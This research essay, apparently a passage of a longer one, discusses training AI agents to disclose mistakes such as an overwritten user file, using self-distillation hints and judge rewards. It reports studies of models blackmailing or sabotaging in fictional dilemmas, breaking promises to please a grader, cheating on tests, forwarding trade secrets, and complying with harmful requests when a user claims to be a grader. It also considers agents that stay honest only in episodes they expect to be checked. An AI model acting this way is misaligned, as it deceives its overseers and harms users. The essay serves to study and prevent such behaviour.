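2. The developer copies the transcript up to that point and adds a hint, such as "If you have damaged a user's file, tell the user before you continue."
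3. The model reads the copy and calculates how probable each possible next token is at every point in the original step 260. It doesn't write a new step.
4. Training moves the probabilities without the hint towards the probabilities with it.

The model with the hint is the *teacher* and the model without it is the *student*. Cursor measures the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The company's post doesn't give a formula, but Yeo and colleagues use almost the same procedure, and their loss for one corrected step is

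$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{|a_t|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_{t,<k}) \,\Big\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid h_t, f, a_{t,<k})\Big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before the step, $f$ is the hint, and $a_{t,<k}$ is the part of the step before token $k$. The teacher $\bar\pi$ has the same weights as the student $\pi_\theta$, but the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

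Suppose that the choice at step 260 comes down to a single token, which begins either a message to the user or the next test command. Without the hint the agent chooses disclosure 5% of the time, and with the hint 80% of the time. The divergence at that token is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.80} + 0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.20} = 1.34.$$

The log ratio of teacher to student probability works as an advantage for each option. It is $\log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$ for disclosure and $\log(0.20/0.95) = -1.56$ for silence. Training can apply both advantages even though the agent stayed silent in this episode, because the loss covers every token the agent could have written at that point. Training on a reward requires a sampled disclosure to compare with the silence. In the running example, the choice arises in only about 100 of 1,000 episodes, and the agent discloses in five of those. With hints, a developer could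 correct each of the other 95.

The hint can also help training distinguish good tokens from bad ones within the step. If the agent's reasoning at step 260 begins by noting that it overwrote the user's file, a penalty for the whole step discourages that thought along with the agent's silence about it. A teacher given a reminder about damaged files would probably assign the thought a higher probability than the student did, so training would reinforce it. The loss does not apply to the listing at step 259 or the overwriting at step 40, which are outside the corrected step.

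### Self-distillation

Cursor's method is a form of *on-policy self-distillation*. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model given extra information, and "on-policy" means that the two are compared on text the student wrote. Three papers from January 2026 developed the idea for single answers, using different kinds of extra information.

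*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes SDFT, which gives the teacher an example of a good answer to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, which gives the teacher either feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, or another attempt that succeeded. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSD, which gives the teacher a worked solution.

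| Method | Test | Before training | Comparison | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | Medical questions | 31.2% | Imitating the examples: 23.5% | 43.7% |
| SDPO | Programming problems | 27.9% | GRPO: 41.2% | 48.8% |
| OPSD | Competition mathematics | 61.8% | GRPO: 64.0% | 64.8% |

The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The OPSD row shows each method's best result during training, and the difference is small. OPSD's main advantage was that it used fewer tokens, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

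Hübotter and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from precise credit. They averaged the teacher's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it received the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version did better than GRPO but worse than the full method. So part of the benefit comes from the content of the feedback and part from applying it to the right tokens.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on mathematics and coding with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On-policy self-distillation improved reasoning only under narrow conditions, chiefly when the teacher and student had compatible styles of reasoning. Otherwise, answers grew longer without getting better, performance declined, or the model's behaviour collapsed.

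### Which way to measure the gap

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and for a rare behaviour the direction matters a great deal. The formula above weights each token by the student's probability, which is known as reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and weights each token by the teacher's probability. For a choice between two options, with probability $p$ of disclosure under the student and $q$ under the teacher, the upward pressure on the student's log-odds of disclosing is

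$$\text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right], \qquad \text{forward: } q - p.$$

The table compares these pressures with $p(1-p)$, the average effect of a reward of 1 for disclosure and 0 for silence. The teacher discloses 80% of the time throughout.

| Student discloses | Reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
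| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

A developer can rescale each column, so only comparisons within a column matter. When the agent almost never discloses, the reward and reverse KL have almost no effect, while forward KL has its strongest effect. Once the agent discloses as often as its teacher, only the reward raises the rate further. It would therefore make sense to train the agent to disclose with hints and forward KL first, then use a judge's reward to raise its rate above the teacher's.

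Experiments on other tasks somewhat support forward KL. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had scored 36.7% on a mathematics competition. After 50 updates it scored 43.9% with forward KL and 37.5% with reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice.

Cursor keeps its ordinary reward for the whole episode alongside the hints. That reward would do little harm in the running example, even if disclosure lowered the pass rate by 0.07. If the developer weighted the two objectives equally, they would balance when the agent disclosed about 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the teacher.

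### Hints in agent episodes

Yeo and colleagues provide the closest test of Cursor's approach. Their model reviewed each failed episode, chose which steps to correct and wrote a hint for each one. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two benchmarks. BFCL v3 tests tool calls in multi-turn conversations, and AppWorld tests agents on tasks in simulated apps.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
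|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback applied to the whole failed episode | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Rewards and hints at every step | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Hint at the first relevant step only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Hints at up to three chosen steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Feedback on the whole episode did about as well as GRPO on BFCL v3, so choosing the step mattered more than adding feedback. Hints from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, raised the results to 48.6% and 20.8%. That is encouraging for training on values, because a developer would probably want a capable judge to write the hints.

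The researchers also tested the placement of the hint without any training. They gave the model the same hint either at the start of a new attempt or just before the step it referred to, after replaying the episode up to that point. On BFCL v3, the hint raised success by 2.7 percentage points when given at the start and by 8.7 points when given at the step. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. These episodes are far shorter than 300 steps, and placement might matter more in the running example, where a reminder at the start would be 130,000 tokens away from the choice.

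A month later, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, found that giving the teacher more information can make it worse at teaching. Their method, HINT, is separate from HINT-SD. They first showed the teacher a complete successful episode of the same task. On τ-bench's retail tasks, this lowered the agent's success rate from 27.2% to 22.5%. They argue that the teacher favoured whatever the successful agent had done, even when it made no sense for the student, whose episode had gone differently.

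They then had the model read each finished episode and write a brief diagnosis for each turn. The teacher saw the diagnosis, the immediate response from the environment and the final result, but none of the later actions. This version reached 34.9%, slightly above GRPO's 33.2%, while using one attempt per task instead of eight and about half the computing time.

One example comes close to a question of honesty. A customer-service agent made up a customer's identity details and used them to search for an account, and the system replied only that it couldn't find the user. A teacher given this reply focused most of its correction on the made-up details in the search, while a teacher given the diagnosis focused on the earlier decision to run that search at all. An error message can draw attention to the symptom, and an agent that says nothing about a damaged file doesn't get an error message.

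### Hints about values

Cursor reports using hints for a range of behaviours, from coding style to how the model communicates, but its post doesn't mention honesty about mistakes. The post also contains no ablation, so the effect of the hints on the finished model is unknown.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) also applies self-distillation to safety rules, but for answers to prompts rather than late choices in agent episodes. It gives the teacher a written safety policy and trains the student to answer the same instructions without seeing the policy. It uses reverse KL on the grounds that safety training should mainly stop the model from giving answers that break the policy. That reasoning suits forbidden answers, but forward KL is a better fit for disclosure because the agent has to start doing it.

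In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), giving the teacher a constitution made its answers short, cautious and much less varied, and the student would learn to answer the same way. The paper proposes training the teacher beforehand on a mixture of answers that follow the constitution and answers that keep the model's normal range of expression. A hint about honesty could cause a similar problem, for example if the teacher apologised at length or stopped work to ask permission for routine edits.

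Differences in style can also outweigh the intended lesson during training. Zhao and colleagues found that connecting words in the reasoning often differed more between teacher and student than the mathematical tokens did. They limited how much any one token could contribute to the loss, which prevented performance from collapsing. A model trained on disclosure could similarly learn the teacher's tone faster than the teacher's choice to speak. Capping each token's contribution would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the contribution of the one token at which the agent chooses to speak.

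These papers make it plausible that a hint could train an agent to disclose damage at step 260, but none of the results described here test this. Even in the agent experiment with the longest episodes, they averaged around a dozen turns.

### When the hint changes nothing

A hint works only if the model already behaves better after reading it. If the hint raised disclosure from 5% to 7%, the divergence at the deciding token would be 0.003 instead of 1.34, and training would barely change the model. A developer can check this before training by sampling step 260 a hundred times with the hint in place.

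Larger models usually make better teachers for themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also found that it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, a student can end up better than its teacher was at the start, as happened in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, where the teacher shared the student's improving weights.

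The hint may also come too late within the step. *EOPSA* (2026), which applies self-distillation to safety, reports that the teacher's guidance collapses late in a response that began badly. Li and colleagues similarly found that the teacher's signal depends on all the text before each token, as well as on the hint's meaning. If the agent's reasoning at step 260 opens with a plan to run the next test, that plan becomes part of the teacher's input, and the teacher may continue it. Most of the useful correction would then fall on the first few tokens.

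Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that their student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. An agent trained with reminders might similarly tell the user that it was following a reminder the user never sent. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed such phrases by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, but at step 260 those could be the tokens that matter most.

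### A hint in the wrong place

A misplaced hint can train the wrong behaviour. Suppose the developer puts the reminder about disclosure at step 40, where the agent overwrites the file. The teacher might still overwrite the file and then report having done so, so the student would learn to cause damage and disclose it. The right hint at step 40 is a reminder to check who owns the file.

A hint can also contain facts that the agent didn't have. Suppose the hint says that the file belonged to the user, but nothing in the first 259 steps showed this. The teacher would confidently report the damage. The student could match the teacher only by guessing, and in other episodes it might report damage it never caused. The developer should therefore check that everything in the hint is in the history or follows from it.

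Judges will inevitably attach some hints to correct steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the model's own diagnoses were wrong or empty. HINT still improved the agent, partly because the student never imitates the diagnosis directly. When they trained the student to copy the corrected actions that came with the diagnoses, it succeeded on 29.1% of the retail tasks, compared with 34.9% for HINT. They also measured the gap by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 per token. This bound limits the damage from any one bad hint.

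The wording of the hint can further reduce the harm from blaming the wrong step. "You damaged a file, so tell the user" would push the teacher towards a false confession at a step where no file was damaged. "If you have damaged a user's file, tell the user" should hardly change what the teacher does there, so the divergence would be small and the student would learn almost nothing from the misplaced hint. A numerical penalty lacks this protection, since it discourages a step just as strongly when that step was blamed by mistake.

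## What the model learns from a rewarded late choice

Suppose that after training, the agent tells the user about the overwritten file at step 260 nearly every time. It could have learned a *habit* of reporting overwritten files, a broader *disposition* to be honest about its own mistakes, or a *belief* that the grader will check, which is why it discloses. All three lead to the same message at step 260 and earn the same reward, so a high disclosure rate in training doesn't show which one the agent has learned.

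To find out, a developer has to change something that matters to one lesson and not to another.

| Test | Habit | Disposition | Belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent discovers that it misreported a test result | Stays silent | Discloses | Discloses if it expects a check |
| The agent overwrites a file in a 1,000-step episode | Discloses if the situation looks familiar | Discloses | Discloses if it thinks the judge reads that far |
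| The agent comes to believe that only the tests count | Discloses | Discloses | Stays silent |

Testing an agent in new situations shows whether it learned only a habit, but does little to distinguish a disposition from a belief about the grader. An agent that expects the grader to look for unreported files could reasonably expect it to look for misreported tests too. Changing what the agent believes about the grader distinguishes a disposition from such a belief.

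Results from longer episodes are harder to interpret, because an honest agent might say nothing at step 900 if it has forgotten what it did at step 40. A useful test would keep the choice fixed and vary only the amount of ordinary work before it, such as 20, 300 and 1,000 steps. A steady decline in disclosure would suggest that the agent was forgetting its earlier actions. A sudden drop just beyond the lengths used in training would suggest that it had learned to disclose only in episodes of about those lengths.

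In practice an agent will probably learn a mixture. If it disclosed 95% of the time when it expected a check and 60% when it didn't, the 35-point gap would measure how much of its honesty depended on the grader.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to measure this gap. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measures how reward-seeking the model is.

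Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not treat the statement as true, or might recognise a test. When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 an open conflict between a grader and a user, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

Researchers applied the method to two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities. Neither checkpoint had safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

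| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 samples, so sampling error can't explain either gap. The late checkpoint went against its developers in both conditions, so its 9% only looks like good conduct. In the 9% condition, the model believed that the company's leadership wanted the task done, but it kept its promise because the grader favored honesty.

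The gap is more informative than the rates. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

The researchers tested whether the late checkpoint simply absorbs documents more readily, using harmless preferences about coding style, such as loops or list comprehensions, on 14 coding evaluations. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was an average, and its strength varied between evaluations.

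Training that rewards cheating also strengthens the effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that other researchers had trained to exploit its tests shifted by 86.

Reading the model's reasoning cannot fully replace this method. On evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

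These checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently, but the finding is still a warning for anyone rewarding honesty at step 260. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against bad conduct may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. An agent rewarded for disclosure could go from believing that the grader ignores files to believing that it checks them, without becoming more honest.

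A developer could check for this with two copies of the finished agent. One would read documents about a judge that compares reports with file changes, and the other would read about a grader that looks only at tests. Both would then continue from the same saved states just before step 260.

### Single answers and coding tasks

A value can also fail to carry over from the setting where the model learned it. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution using about 25 million tokens of documents and 5,104 example answers. In the 60 GRPO updates that followed, the judge scored only single answers, some of them to questions about not gaming a metric.

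Afterwards, the models cheated less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks whose prompts reveal a grading rule that the model can exploit. One example is a thank-you note scored by how often it contains words like "grateful". The models cheated about as often as the original on Impossible-SWEbench, where the tests contradict the task and can be passed only by cheating.

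The evaluation of harmful agent actions gives the model a company's emails to read and tests whether it does things such as forwarding confidential documents to an outsider. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of samples. The rate was 9.6% for the model whose constitution justified its rules only by saying they were assigned, and 6.5% for the model whose constitution listed the rules without any reason. For the model whose constitution derived its other rules from loyalty to America, the rate was 3.7%, which isn't clearly different from the original.

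In one transcript, the system prompt told the first of these models to serve Chinese interests, and the model forwarded trade secrets and justified this as following the developer's instruction. One possible cause is that training on assigned rules made the model more willing to obey any rules it found in the prompt, but this is a guess from a single example.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained two of the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, in episodes of up to 32 tool calls. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a similar set of shorter programming problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models reached 52% and 13%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. After ordinary training on bug fixes, their rates were 0.5% and 6.4%.

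In another version, about a quarter of the tokens in each update came from constitution questions, with the judge's verdict as the reward. For comparison, the researchers replaced these questions with ordinary chat requests. The constitution questions did not reduce cheating on the coding tests. On School of Reward Hacks, though, the two models cheated in 26% and 24% of cases, compared with 37% for both with chat requests. The reward therefore improved conduct in single answers, where the researchers had applied it, but not in the coding tasks.

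This is good evidence that what a model learns from short answers can fail to carry over to agent work, at least if the model is small. It is much weaker evidence about where to place a reward, because none of the models received the constitution judge's verdict on a coding episode, let alone on a single step. The experiment therefore can't show that a later reward would have worked better. The researchers suggest that constitution rewards might have more effect in agent environments.

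Unusually strong incentives also worked against what the model learned from the constitution. Every coding environment could reward the model for cheating, whereas silence in the running example raises the pass rate by at most 0.07. Even 32 tool calls are only about a tenth of a 300-step episode.

### Teaching reasons and traits

Larger models have transferred short lessons more successfully. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Anthropic reports in a shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, that rerunning its alignment training on a smaller model reduced such actions only slightly before progress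 stopped.

The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of transcripts and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas.

| Training transcripts | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for its action | 30 million | About 3% |
| More transcripts with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
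| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on transcripts of good behaviour in nearly the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. Training on transcripts of an AI advising users worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger, even though the AI giving the advice faced no dilemma and used no tools.

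Most of the reduction in misaligned actions came from the quality of the reasoning. The researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%.

The advice also seems to have taught the model something closer to a disposition. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score without a similar improvement elsewhere. A developer who both trains and tests on damaged files risks the same result.

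Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. A disposition can evidently be tied to a character, so a harness that gives the agent another name and role might weaken it. The harness's effect is conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

Anthropic's researchers also tried a compromise between chat and agent training. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat environments, although the model never needed the tools. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

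In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used rewards instead of examples. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as law and education. The reward depended on fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same compute, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and the new model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

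In a stricter test, a model was trained only on conversations about health. It still improved on evaluations outside health, including one with impossible coding tasks, where its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. That is substantial transfer from conversation to code, though the model still cheated often.

In another control, the researchers kept all the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original reward. The model therefore had to be rewarded for acting well in situations that call for honesty, not just encounter them.

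Part of the gain could come from caution or from recognising tests. On the alignment evaluations, the model refused 23.9% of requests, up from 13.2%, and in everyday chats it refused 2.7%, up from 1.5%. But where neither model refused, it did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The smaller gain on real traffic is consistent with the model recognising some tests, although those evaluations may also have left less room for improvement.

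Several differences could explain why this training carried over to code and the constitution training of gpt-oss-20b did not. OpenAI's model was probably much more capable, the training ran longer, and the rest of its data was standard instead of deliberately rewarding cheating. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded. They found that the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic notes that it did not test whether gains from its automated alignment training survive extensive training on other tasks.

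### Dose and wording

How much training a disposition takes may depend heavily on the model. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give four open models a precise attitude to risk. They chose it because a cautious agent might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. The target was the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x},$$

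where $x$ is a gain in dollars. An agent with this utility values a coin flip for \$100 at about \$38. It would therefore prefer a certain \$40 to the flip, but prefer the flip to a certain \$5.

The researchers wrote constitutions describing this attitude and gave them to the teacher in on-policy self-distillation. They trained the student on 960 open-ended situations, such as managing money or allocating computing time. None used the format of the main test, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

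The two Gemma models barely changed during about the first 2 million tokens, then improved sharply. A developer who stopped at 1 million would have concluded that the method didn't work on these models. The two Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well below their teachers, so the 2-million-token threshold is not a general rule.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies directly on menus of gambles. When a test removed the menu, these copies often answered in their old format and put the entire budget into the gamble, as one would expect from a habit. On four tests with changed formats, including one that required a tool call, the best constitution-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained copies. This comparison somewhat favors the constitutions because it uses the best of twelve. On Gemma, the menu-trained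 copies did as well or better.

The training also changed behavior more broadly than intended. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where a gamble becomes worthwhile, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. An agent trained to admit mistakes might similarly start reporting every temporary file.

If disclosure also needed about 2 million tokens of training, that would be 4,000 steps of 500 tokens each. Waiting for the situation to arise naturally would take 40,000 episodes, while continuing 100 saved states eight times each would provide 400,000 tokens, a fifth of the total. The comparison is rough because self-distillation gives a signal on every token while a judge's reward gives one number per step, and because the threshold comes from one trait in two models.

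Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures of the form "whenever this happens, I do that", and adding worked examples usually made the models less risk-averse. The first finding is in tension with the earlier advice to word hints conditionally, because a conditional hint is a procedure and might teach a narrower lesson. A developer could add a statement of character to the conditional hint, though Dhoot and colleagues did not test this combination.

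### Short lessons or late rewards

One strategy, then, is to teach honesty in short contexts and rely on the model to apply it at step 260. Its main advantage is that it needs far fewer tokens. A thousand different scenarios of 2,000 tokens each use 2 million tokens, whereas 1,000 natural exposures in the running example take 10,000 episodes and 1.5 billion tokens. A judge can read each short scenario in full, so it is likely to judge more accurately. The scenarios can also cover far more kinds of mistake than a developer could find in long episodes, and work by Kutasov, Jagadeesh and their colleagues suggests that variety and good reasons help a model apply a value in new situations.

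The alternative is to reward disclosure where it occurs. A late reward trains the agent to notice the moral question among file listings and test output, whereas short scenarios usually make the question prominent. It also applies in the same setting as the reward for passing tests, so it can counter any pressure to stay silent there. Claude 4's failures with tools and the failed transfer to coding in gpt-oss-20b both suggest that an agent can fail to apply a lesson learned in conversation, either because it doesn't recognise the situation or because other rewards compete with the lesson. However, late rewards require a lot of compute and cover few situations, so the agent is more likely to learn a habit or a belief about the grader.

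Much of this disagreement depends on why the agent stays silent. It may not value honesty enough, or it may value it but fail to see that it applies. A developer could distinguish these cases by restoring the episode just before step 260 and having the user ask, "Did you change anything outside the project?" If the agent admits the damage when asked but rarely volunteers it, more short lessons about honesty would probably achieve little, and practice at the late choice would be worth the extra compute. If it denies the damage even when asked, the problem is more basic, and it makes sense to start with short scenarios, which take less compute.

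The strategies also combine well, as Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents, reasoned examples and varied environments added up. None of the studies above directly compares short lessons with late rewards. A fair comparison would give both the same judge, principles and compute, then test the agents on mistakes that neither had met in training, at several episode lengths and with changed beliefs about the grader. At present the case for starting with short lessons is stronger, because researchers have shown that these lessons can transfer widely. The main reason to add late rewards is that this transfer has sometimes failed.

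### When the judge checks only some episodes

Judging every long episode is expensive, so a developer may check only some of them. What the agent learns then depends on whether it can tell which episodes are checked. Suppose silence about the file reduces the reward by 0.2 when the judge checks, and disclosure lowers the pass rate by 0.07.

| Episodes the judge checks | Expected penalty for silence | Behaviour with the highest reward |
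|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.10 in every episode | Always disclose |
| A random tenth | 0.02 in every episode | Never disclose |
| A random tenth, with a penalty of 2 | 0.20 in every episode | Always disclose |
| The shorter half | 0.20 in short episodes, 0 in long ones | Disclose only in short episodes |

With random checks and a penalty of 0.2, disclosure earns a higher expected reward than silence only if the judge checks more than 35% of episodes (0.07 divided by 0.2). A larger penalty can make up for fewer checks, but it adds noise and makes each false alarm more damaging. If the judge checks a random tenth of episodes, it takes about 36 silent exposures for the average penalty to be two standard errors above zero, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

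The last row of the table is more worrying because a developer might skip long episodes, which take the most work to judge. The judge checks half of all episodes, as in the first row, but the agent gets the most reward by being honest in short episodes and silent in long ones.

The table shows which behaviour scores best, but whether training would produce that behaviour is conjecture. An agent might never learn the pattern, or it might also be honest in the unchecked episodes.

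Khursheed and colleagues showed that a model can learn such a boundary when the rewards are strong enough. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests if the user first claimed to be one of its graders, and penalised it for answering the same requests without that claim. Midway through training, the model also answered up to a third of the requests without the claim. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the claim and under 1% without it. In 94% of those harmful answers, its reasoning cited the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. However, this training directly rewarded bad conduct when the claim was present, and leaving an episode unchecked puts much weaker pressure on the model.

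A related experiment suggests how an agent might reconcile a rule with rewards for breaking it. The researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. Reasoning that the rules did not apply preceded 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's. In one case, the model dismissed a homemade blade as "just a small weapon".

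An agent that had learned to value honesty and was then rewarded for staying silent in unchecked episodes might develop similar excuses, for example that the user's file was only temporary, though this is conjecture. Choosing episodes to check at random, regardless of length, would at least give the agent no pattern to learn in which episodes are checked. If the developer can check only a few long episodes, they can raise the penalty in proportion to how rarely those episodes are checked, provided that a second judge or a person confirms each violation first.
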